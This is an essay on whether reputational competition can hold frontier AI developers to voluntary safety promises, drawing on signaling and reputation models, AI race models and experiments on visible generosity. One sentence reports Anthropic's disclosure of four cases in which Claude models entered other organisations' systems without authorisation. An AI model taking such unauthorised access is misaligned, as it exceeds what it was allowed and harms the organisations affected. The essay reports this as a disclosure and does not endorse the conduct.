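# Can reputational competition among powerful actors constrain AI developers?

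## The question and the promises AI developers have made

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known in the United States. Since 2023 they have made public safety promises to test their models, report what they find, hold back a dangerous model and, since September 2026, slow down. These promises are voluntary, and none came with a penalty for breaking it. A company that keeps one at some expense may do so partly because it wants others to think well of it.

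Reputational competition is rivalry for the good opinion of people whose opinion brings rewards. AI companies and their leaders plainly engage in it. It is much less clear whether it can hold them to promises that put them at a disadvantage, given that the companies also compete for revenue, capital and a technical lead.

### Reputation, status and who grants them

Reputation is what people believe about an actor's quality or likely conduct, based mostly on its past record. Any number of developers can have a reputation for careful testing at the same time. Status, by contrast, is an actor's rank in the esteem of a group, so one actor can rise only if another falls.

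Patterson, Cavazos and Washington (2014) noted that management researchers have long treated reputation and status as important influences on organisations, but the two may work differently. *Getting What You Need*, a study of American professional basketball, argues that reputation affects the quality of the product more than status does, while status has the stronger effect on revenue. Basketball is very different from AI, but if something similar holds in AI, a developer could profit from being admired without being especially good at what people admire it for.

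Status and reputation also affect a decision at different stages. According to *Changing focus*, by Collet, Bruyaka and colleagues, people who must choose among organisations first use status as a shortcut to draw up a shortlist, and only then do the harder work of comparing reputations within it. An engineer who chose an employer this way might ask which of three or four leading laboratories takes safety most seriously, without considering a more careful company outside that group. A developer that wants credit for caution therefore has a reason to remain among the leading laboratories, which is difficult if being cautious means going slower.

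An AI developer's standing depends on several audiences that don't all want the same thing. Recruits can take their skills to a rival. Customers can take their money elsewhere, though they mostly see whether a model is reliable and know little about how its developer handled the risks. Scientific peers can judge the quality of a company's published safety research. Investors hear about both potential gains and risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

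Officials and rival chief executives are the most visible judges. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea later that day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The same position hurt Amodei's standing in Washington. Basu called him a "bogeyman" for President Trump's movement. A promise of restraint can raise a company's standing with one audience and lower it with another, so whether reputation gives the company a reason to make one depends on whose opinion it needs most that year.

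### What a developer can promise

Promises about AI safety differ in how much they demand of developers, and promises to disclose information demand the least. In 2023, for example, companies told the White House that they would publicly report their systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use. Writing such a report takes staff time and may embarrass the company, but it does not require changing the product or delaying its release.

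A promise to test goes further, because testing takes time and can reveal problems the company then has to deal with. The same White House commitments included internal and external security testing before release, done partly by independent experts.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. A company that withholds a model to keep this promise gives up the income from it, and may already have spent a great deal on it.

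Slowing down is the promise that puts a company at the greatest competitive disadvantage, because a slower company falls behind in everything it makes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei, the CEO, also disclosed that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

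This ordering is only a rough guide. Some disclosures hurt the company that makes them. Anthropic, for example, reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). And a promise to withhold a model requires no sacrifice until a model crosses the threshold, so a company can get credit for the promise for years before anyone learns whether it would keep it.

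### The promises so far

The White House under President Biden secured the first major set of promises in July 2023 from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

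The companies made eight commitments under three headings. On product safety, they promised to test their systems before release and to share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights and to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. On public trust, they promised to use technical means such as watermarks to show when content is AI-generated, to issue public reports, to research risks to society, and to use AI on large social problems such as cancer and climate change.

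Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, pointed out that the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company some way behind the frontier could therefore release a new model that the commitments did not cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version gave criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the signatories. Fortune (2023) observed on the day of the first signing that some commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

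The Seoul commitments were more definite. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the commitments in May 2024. There were again sixteen signatories, but the list was different and more international, and included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

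A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes how such a policy is meant to work. The developer first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless something reduced it. One threshold might be a model's ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The developer then assesses its models against the thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It explains how it will keep risks below them, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or guarding the weights more closely. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer continues only if it judges that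 the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme case it stops.

That is a real promise to withhold, and far more specific than anything in the White House text. But the developer sets the thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. It may also keep details private if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Most developers published frameworks, and several later loosened them.

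The pledges of September 2026 concern pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that the other chief executives endorsed, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. The essay's one immediate commitment was to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that OpenAI made the same commitment within days. On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord created no new legal requirements, so it relies almost entirely on reputation. Trump described it as "morally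 binding".

### The race to the top and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gave a full statement of Anthropic's theory of why such promises should spread. He starts from the claim that the risks of AI depend on how carefully developers build it and how societies govern it. Since many actors can build powerful AI, one careful company does little good unless it also changes what the others do. Amodei sees several ways for it to do so. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that the company publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes other employers to match those practices. Publishing detailed analyses of risk helps the public oversee the whole industry. This is the "race to the top", which Amodei says does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

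Amodei's best evidence comes from hiring. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in X. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He thinks it is strong, but that people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions that nobody coordinates.

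The mechanism is plausible and unusually concrete for a claim of this kind, but the account comes from an interested party. "Much more interested in X" could also mean that a company set up a safety team or only that it added a paragraph to its careers page. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, raised a further doubt in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite X whether or not it influenced them, so rivals may get a false idea of how much recruits care. He still thought the effects were usually good.

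Amodei concedes a larger difficulty. The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, because a leader has more influence on the others, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example, Anthropic induces its rivals to join both the race to the top and the race to superintelligence, which is a bad trade if the standard of safety at "the top" is still far too low. Amodei answers that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is more mixed, and that the company only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

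Other critics think the rivalry itself is the problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a few unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". On this view, new technologies develop toward whatever is profitable, and only regulation changes what is profitable. More generally, a company that keeps a safety promise bears the burden itself, while much of the benefit goes to everybody else. A rival that skips the precaution saves time and may take its customers. The company also wins esteem when it announces the promise, but the burden comes later, when fewer people are watching. Each company therefore has a reason to weaken its promise a little, and each time one does, the others can more easily justify doing the same.

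Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for slowing it. A leading company would give up less in a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up, so its support for one is weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. A delay that the leader imposes only on itself is better evidence.

Hardly anyone argues that reputation is enough without law. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and most of his November essay is a proposal for legislation. The two sides disagree about how much reputation can do where law is missing, and about whether the people whose esteem companies seek can tell if a company has kept a promise or only announced it.

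### What would count as restraint

A prosocial commitment is a public promise that benefits others and that its maker keeps even when doing so requires a sacrifice. A hollow signal is a public promise that earns esteem but changes little of what its maker does. The two can look identical on the day they are announced. Distinguishing them, and judging whether reputation influenced the company, requires answering four questions: did the promise change the company's behaviour, did keeping it require a sacrifice, could outsiders check that it was kept, and did the company act for the sake of its reputation or for some other reason?

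It is hard to tell whether a promise changed what a company did. A company that was already hiring outside testers before July 2023 could keep its promise to the White House by carrying on as before. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that signatories report afterwards what they had done, so that the public could see whether the commitment had made a difference. Without such reports, they warned, a commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

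The other questions can have different answers, as the protection of model weights shows. Protecting them properly is expensive, but outsiders can see very little of that work, since publishing the details may help an intruder. The weights are also the company's most valuable property, so it would have good reason to guard them even if its reputation were not at stake.

Motive is the hardest of the four, especially when the audience is officials. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. A company that slows down for that reason is managing its standing in Washington, but it is also responding to the threat of a law, and its restraint may last only as long as that threat.

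## Theory: when a good name makes a promise credible

A developer that makes a safety promise usually knows better than anyone else whether it intends to keep it. Outsiders can judge only by the promise and the conduct they can observe. Economists have studied situations like this since the 1970s, mostly in job markets and consumer goods markets. Their models give fairly exact conditions under which outsiders should believe a promise, and under which the company has a reason to keep it.

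### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can enforce. Such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and an employer who can offer her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim.

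Careful and careless developers both gain when recruits and officials think they are careful, so both will say they take safety seriously. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell from that claim whether a developer is careful.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between, where speaker and listener want similar but not identical things. Suppose the speaker always wants to seem slightly better than the truth. Precise claims then can't be credible, because the listener would discount them and the speaker would exaggerate more to compensate. Vague claims can be credible, because if the listener will only believe "low", "middling" or "high", the smallest available exaggeration may be too big to be worth making. The speaker therefore reports only which of a few ranges the truth lies in, and can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.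 A developer and a government both want to avoid a catastrophe but may disagree about how much delay is worth accepting. The developer's warning that a model is dangerous therefore deserves some belief, though less belief is due to the developer's exact estimate of the risk.

Every cheap-talk model also has an equilibrium in which listeners ignore what they hear, so speakers have no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave like this. They argue that people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

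A company that publishes a false safety policy risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, so these policies are not quite cheap talk, meaning claims that carry no penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure at two ends of a continuum. When lying carries some penalty, speakers still inflate their claims, and many of them bunch together at the highest ones. A small risk of embarrassment is therefore not enough to make companies describe themselves accurately.

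### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would lose more than it gained by copying it. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its main example, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and an employer can't tell them apart. Schooling doesn't change what they produce, but a level of schooling y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y\* and 1 to everybody else. Reaching y\* raises a worker's wage by 1, which is less than it costs a less productive worker if y\* is above 1, and more than it costs a more productive worker if y\* is below 2. So for any y\* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it, and the employer's belief that they are the more productive ones turns out to be correct.

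The sorting depends on the difference in cost between the two groups. If an expensive act costs everybody the same, either everybody will do it or nobody will. Applied to promises, with B as the benefit an actor gets when others believe it, the condition for an informative signal is:

cost to a sincere actor ≤ B < cost to an insincere actor

Suppose the benefit B is 10 (all figures here are illustrative). Publishing a safety policy costs a sincere developer 1 and an insincere one 2, since the insincere one must word it more carefully. The sincere developer gains 9 and the insincere one gains 8, so both publish, and the policy doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. Admitting outside evaluators costs the sincere developer 6, mostly in staff time and the risk of leaks. It costs the insincere developer 14, because the evaluators would also find things it would rather hide or have to fix. The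 sincere developer therefore gains 4 by admitting them, while the insincere one would lose 4 and so finds a reason to refuse. In September 2026, several developers promised to admit evaluators of this kind.

If officials begin to favour companies that admit evaluators and B rises to 15, the insincere developer will admit them too, and admitting them will no longer show who is sincere. The same happens if that developer can cut its cost from 14 to 9 by restricting what evaluators may see or publish. Evaluators may still do some good inside a careless company, but outsiders would have to judge the company by what the evaluators found rather than by its decision to admit them.

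To be believed, a developer only needs to make a sacrifice that an insincere rival would refuse to make. A bigger sacrifice is not necessarily a better signal. In Spence's example, any education requirement y\* between 1 and 2 distinguishes the productive workers from the rest, so an employer who insists on 1.9 makes the productive workers get more education but learns nothing extra.

Signals also show only what a company is like when it sends them, and companies change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI against them. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the feared act difficult or impossible later. The nearest equivalent for a developer might be to give an outside body the power to stop a training run. A company that retains that power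 needs a continuing reason to keep its word.

### The reputational bond

Spence deliberately left reputation out of his account of signaling. His job applicants are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers have to rely on the cost of the signal instead. A company that deals with the same customers, recruits and officials year after year can offer its good name as security for its promises. This reputational bond is the future benefit of the good name, which the company loses if others see it break a promise and punish it.

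Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this bond is enough to make a seller deliver the quality it promised, with no court to enforce the contract. They assumed that managers care only about money, but their other assumptions make reputation more effective. Customers in their model tell each other everything at no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them in the next period.

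Even then, reputation fails in a perfectly competitive market. The price only just covers the cost of good quality, so a firm gives up no profit by losing future sales and will always cheat. A firm has reason to be honest only if customers pay it a premium, and the present value of all future premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler describe the premium as a kind of "protection money". Competing firms then tend to spend it on assets such as advertising and a recognisable brand, which serve as collateral because they lose their value if customers leave. An AI developer's data centres are weaker collateral than their price suggests, because a disgraced developer could rent them to somebody else.

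The economist Carl Shapiro calculated the premium in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), and a later article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A seller with a good name can "milk" it by cutting quality to the minimum, selling for one more period at the old price and then leaving the market. Suppose the good version costs 100 to make, the minimum version costs 60, and the interest rate is 10% a period. The seller must charge at least 104, a premium of 4 over cost, for honesty to pay. At that price, milking earns a profit of 44 at once, while honesty earns 4 every period, starting now, which is also worth 44 today.

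The problem is worse when customers are slow to notice quality. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something they may not detect even after buying the product. If customers have only a one-in-five chance of noticing quality in any period, the premium must rise from 4 to 20.

The same reasoning works for promises that have nothing to do with a product's quality. Let C be what it costs the company to keep a promise, and therefore what it saves by breaking it. Let R be the yearly value of its good name, and p the chance that others see a breach and punish it. The last term, δ (delta), is the weight the company puts on next year compared with this year. Next year's R is worth δR today, the following year's is worth δ²R, and all the future years together are worth δR/(1 − δ). The company keeps the promise if

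C ≤ p × δR/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the size of the bond. With R = 10 and a promise that costs 30, it gives these results:

| Weight on next year (δ) | Chance of detection and punishment (p) | Size of the bond | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | keeps the promise |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.5 | breaks it |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | breaks it |

Better monitoring would solve the problem at δ = 0.9, where the company keeps its promise whenever p is at least one third, but not at δ = 0.6. There the bond would be only 15 even if the company were certain that others would catch and punish it.

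p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach multiplied by the chance that they punish it once they notice, so noticing without punishing deters no better than not noticing at all. If outsiders notice seven breaches in ten and punish half of those, p is 0.35 and the bond is 31.5, just enough for the patient company to keep its promise. If they notice as many but punish only a third of them, the bond drops to 21 and the company breaks its promise.

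### Short contests and hidden models

The weight δ reflects both ordinary discounting and the chance that the company's good name will still matter next year. Some developers may expect the AI contest to end within a few years because one of them will build systems so capable that the others can't catch up. Suppose such a company discounts money at 5% a year and thinks there is a one-in-three chance each year that somebody wins. Even if its managers aren't short-sighted, its δ is about 0.63, close to that of the impatient company in the table, and with p = 0.5 its bond is less than 9.

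If everyone knew when the contest would end, the bond would disappear. Klein and Leffler explain that a firm in its last period has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers who know this pay only for minimum quality. The period before that then becomes the last one that matters, so the firm cheats there too, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the end date prevents this, and nobody knows when the AI contest will end or whether it will have a winner.

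The bond may be larger than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more to lose later. If R starts at 10 next year and then grows by 50% a year, the bond at δ = 0.6 and p = 0.5 rises from 7.5 to 30, just enough to protect the promise in the table. However, that growth would have to continue for as long as the contest did. Second, a developer that won the contest might need the consent of governments and the public more than ever. A developer that believes this will look further ahead, and so has more reason to keep its word now than one that expects victory to free it from needing anybody's approval.

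Internal use of AI models mostly affects p. Klein and Leffler's customers discover cheating because they buy the product, but a developer's customers don't buy the models it uses only for its own research, so they won't notice if it skimps on testing them. Detection depends on employees who speak up, evaluators with inside access, or an accident too large to hide. A promise about internal models could easily fall in the last row of the table, where even a patient company breaks its word. Employees may be the best audience for such a promise, since they see far more than customers do and the company can't easily replace them.

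Even when a developer sells a model and the harm is public, people may not blame the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model of firms that build products on another company's AI, assumes that accidents do not directly hurt the AI provider's reputation, because it does not fully control how the other firms train and deploy the system. That assumption is probably too strong for developers as famous as OpenAI or Google, but shared control can still make p low. Blame can also spread too widely. Klein and Leffler point out that if customers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, and each firm has less reason to take care.

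### Status and the wish to look good

The bond formula covers reputation but not status, which is a matter of rank. Competition for status pushes developers toward whatever their audience ranks them on, and AI developers have some audiences that rank them by caution and others that rank them by capability. If one developer delays a release by four weeks, a rival that wants to outrank it on caution must delay for longer, while rivalry over capability makes developers release sooner.

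*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who do good partly for esteem, such as voters, volunteers and blood donors. People in the model contribute because they care about the cause, get some material reward, and want to look generous and not greedy. Observers see what someone contributes but must guess at the mix of motives behind it.

More publicity therefore gives people who want esteem a stronger reason to contribute, but it also makes observers suspect that they are contributing for the esteem. In one version of the model, once publicity is high, its total effect on contributions grows only as the cube root of publicity, so eight times as much publicity doubles the effect. If praise can restrain AI companies, the first public attention should help a good deal and additional attention much less.

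Threats create the same kind of doubt as rewards. If a company slows down under the threat of a harsh law, outsiders learn little about what it will do when they can't see its work.

Bénabou and Tirole also explain why some good behaviour becomes a norm while other kinds remain rare. When most people do something decent, the few who hold out face stigma. That stigma grows as more people join in, which pushes still more to join. By contrast, the few who perform heroic acts do so for the honour, which shrinks as more people do the same.

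Publishing a safety framework probably counts as ordinary decency. Once most large developers have one, a developer without one stands out, so the practice can spread without much help. Withholding a finished and profitable model is closer to heroism, and the first company to do it gets most of the credit. If that is right, reputational competition will tend to spread promises that require little sacrifice through the whole industry and leave the more demanding ones to a few companies. Excuses make this worse, because the stigma of not acting is weaker when observers think a developer may have had no chance to act. A developer that has never withheld a model can always say that none of its models was dangerous enough, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true unless they can check the test results.

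Competition for esteem can also be wasteful. Whatever reputation contributors gain in this model, others lose. Bénabou and Tirole show that when several charities compete for donors, they may demand sacrifices that let the most committed donors stand out but do nothing for the cause. They call this "holier-than-thou" competition. AI developers could similarly compete over the length of a pause, and a company could win without using the extra weeks for any safety work.

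### Close rivals

For AI developers, C, the cost of keeping a promise, depends heavily on how close their rivals are. Suppose being the first to build some very powerful system is worth 200. If a promised safety delay raises a developer's chance of losing that position by 5 percentage points, C is 10. If rivals are close behind and the same delay raises the chance by 15 points, C is 30.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care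 who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can catch up only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it doesn't try, its expected payoff from the leader's success is s(1 − e). So it will hold back as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to catch up is therefore Δ/e.

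With enmity at its maximum, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If enmity is halved, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

The teams in the race model are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. For two teams with maximum enmity, and capability varying over the same range as safety, the chance of disaster is 50% if they know no one's capability and 67% if they know everyone's. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. This is compatible with the bond formula, in which more information makes promises stronger, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Information about conduct, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, raises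 p. Information about capability is dangerous in the race model because a developer that learns its rival is only weeks behind has a reason to cut corners. The model therefore gives a reason for caution about publishing exactly how close the competitors are, but no reason to hide safety practices.

The race model is very simple. Its teams have no reputation to protect, and any precaution slows them down. Some safety work also makes a product more useful, in which case C is lower than the model suggests and could be negative.

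Two more recent studies use a race that lasts for several rounds. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances 1 step in a round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it does not. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round whatever the other company does, but it builds up a risk that the company will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives each company's expected total payoff, before allowing for that risk, as 59 if both are always safe and 68 if both are always unsafe. Once the risk is above about 13%, both companies would do better if both were safe, but each is still tempted to be unsafe in every round.

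A shared standard reduces this temptation. If all the leading developers take the same precaution, none loses its position by doing so, and C falls for everyone. Without a standard, each weakened promise makes another more likely. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance, found no forum in which developers must justify their safety decisions. A public standard would also make breaches easier to recognise, which would raise p.

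Law can strengthen the bond by setting a minimum standard. In Shapiro's model, raising that minimum reduces what a seller can gain by cutting quality while still charging for its good reputation. If the cheapest legal version in the earlier example cost 80 to make instead of 60, the premium needed to keep the seller honest would fall from 4 to 2. A modest safety law could therefore make voluntary promises above the legal minimum more credible, even though the law does not mention them.

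### Conditions for real restraint

These models give five conditions under which reputation can hold a developer to a promise that hurts it:

- Outsiders can see whether the company did what it promised, including with models that it uses only internally.
- Some audience whose opinion is valuable to the company cares enough to punish a breach, and ranks developers by restraint at least partly.
- The company expects to need its good name for many years.
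- The promise includes an act that would cost an insincere company more than it could gain from being trusted.
- Rivals accept the same standard, so that the company does not lose its position by keeping its word.

A developer can partly make up for a short horizon with a costly signal, because it makes the sacrifice immediately. If it admits evaluators or delays a training run this month, outsiders learn something about it even if the contest will be over in two years. They learn much less from its promise to withhold a dangerous model next year, because by then the developer may have little reason to care what they think. The sooner a developer expects the contest to end, the more weight outsiders should give to what it has already given up.

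## Experiments on status, visibility and generosity

The models of reputation rest on two assumptions, that people will give something up to be well thought of and that observers will reward them for it. Psychologists and economists have tested both on people rather than companies, mostly students playing for small sums. Unlike someone studying the history of an industry, an experimenter can vary who sees an act while holding everything else fixed.

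### Giving when others can see

Many of these experiments use a public goods game, in which each player keeps some money or puts it into a shared pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they paid in. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a typical version, with four players who may each invest €1 in a pot that then doubles. If all four invest, each gains €1. If only three do, those three gain 50 cents each and the fourth gains €1.50. A player who wants only money should never invest, even though everybody does better when all invest than when none do. An AI developer faces a similar choice when a precaution would protect everyone but slow down the developer that takes it.

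Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) alternated this game with another, in which players decided whether to help someone whose past behaviour they knew. Players kept contributing to the pot while they expected more rounds of the helping game, but contributions soon collapsed when they expected none.

Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, tested visibility more directly. They put 66 students, aged about 17, into groups of three and gave each student 100 pence to divide between a private fund and a group fund. They doubled the group fund and split it equally among the three members, so each penny given cost the giver a third of a penny. After the first round, half the groups (the public groups) learned what each member had given, and the other half (the private groups) learned nothing. In the second round, students gave an average of 68 pence in the public groups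 and 57 pence in the private ones. The difference, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, is modest for so small a sample, but gifts rose between rounds only in the public groups. Some of the rise may have had nothing to do with reputation, because students in the public groups also saw what their partners gave and may have matched it.

The evidence that observers reward generosity is stronger. Students chose the biggest giver as leader 82% of the time in the public groups and 36% in the private groups, where chance alone would give about one in three. The biggest givers gained status but earned 146 pence on average, 20 pence less than the others. Hardy and Van Vugt use the term "competitive altruism" for people trying to outdo each other in generosity because it brings status.

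Their second study is closer to what AI developers promise, because its players helped others by holding back. The 150 university students played in groups of three. Each student could take money from a common pot of 500 pence, but if the group took more than 500 in total, all three got nothing. Once everyone had seen who took what, the average amount taken fell from 142 pence to 126. Students also strongly preferred to play a later game with the person who had taken least. The study had no groups whose choices stayed private for comparison, so the fall might partly reflect a fear of emptying the pot.

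The published version of the paper, *Nice Guys Finish First*, adds that the status rewards of altruism rise with its cost, as expected if observers treat generosity as a costly signal. Observers don't necessarily check whether the sacrifice helped anyone, though. In two other experiments, people gave more in public even when others had already provided the good or the group had no chance of obtaining it, and these wasteful gifts still raised the giver's status. Such gifts resemble the useless sacrifices in Bénabou and Tirole's "holier-than-thou" competition.

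Making only a few players' behaviour visible can be enough to increase a group's generosity. In *Shame and honour drive cooperation*, Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues (2011) ran anonymous public goods games with six players. They told some groups that they would expose the two least generous players after ten rounds, and others that they would reveal the two most generous. Each announcement raised donations by about 50% over the control groups. The similar effects of shame and honour are encouraging for anyone who hopes to influence companies by publishing ratings of them.

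*Does observability affect prosociality?*, a 2018 meta-analysis, found that being observed has a small positive effect on prosocial behaviour, and that the size of the effect varies with the conditions. Real observation had a slightly larger effect than manipulations that only made people feel watched. A separate meta-analysis by Northover and colleagues found that pictures of eyes have no overall effect on generosity, although some early experiments had suggested that they increase it. Developers' general sense that the public is interested in AI safety may likewise affect them less than an assessor who reads their test results.

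### Competing to be chosen

Observers who can choose a partner can reward generosity with more than approval. In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, Barclay and Willer (2007) tried to separate the effect of being chosen from the effect of being seen. According to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, two adults could each give up to $10, which the experimenters doubled and split between them, and a third person then joined one of the two. In some sessions the match was random, and the third person either knew or didn't know what each had given. In others the third person knew and could choose. People gave most when the third person could choose, and third persons tended to choose the more generous partner. Observers were also more sceptical of generosity when a dishonest giver had more to gain.

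People evidently know that generosity can be strategic. *Kill them with kindness* (2026), a preliminary survey, asked 103 women to describe a case of another woman using kindness or generosity to gain status or manipulate others, and 101 gave an answer. The question invited such stories, so the survey can't show how common the behaviour is.

Later evidence for the extra effect of being chosen is weaker than for the effect of being seen. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, ran a much larger online experiment with 2,253 people. After a stranger treated somebody else unfairly, 902 of them could each spend up to 45 of their 50 cents, some on helping the victim and others on punishing the culprit. Compared with people who acted in secret, those who knew a future partner would see their decision spent about 5 cents more, and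 those whom the partner could also choose spent about 8 cents more. The 3-cent difference between the last two groups could easily have been due to chance.

Batistoni and colleagues suggest that their result differed from the 2007 one because being chosen in the earlier experiment guaranteed new money. In theirs, the chosen person received only what the partner decided to send, which could be nothing, and people may not compete hard for such an uncertain reward. A developer that delays a model in the hope that recruits and officials will reward it later faces a similarly uncertain return. Batistoni and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and about a third of the participants making these decisions misunderstood some part of the incentives, though excluding them barely changed the results.

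When two helpers in this experiment had spent different amounts, the chooser picked the more generous one 63 times out of 65. This made sense, since people who had spent more on helping also returned more of the money that partners later entrusted to them. Choosers favored heavier punishers less consistently, picking them 36 times out of 56. Punishment can come from spite as well as fairness, so it reveals less about the punisher. By the same logic, a developer that attacks a careless rival may win less trust than one that takes a costly precaution itself.

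People choosing partners often have to rely on what others tell them. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021) found that cooperation still rose when players could gossip about one another and choose partners. Cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors, who were therefore less reliable sources of information about other players.

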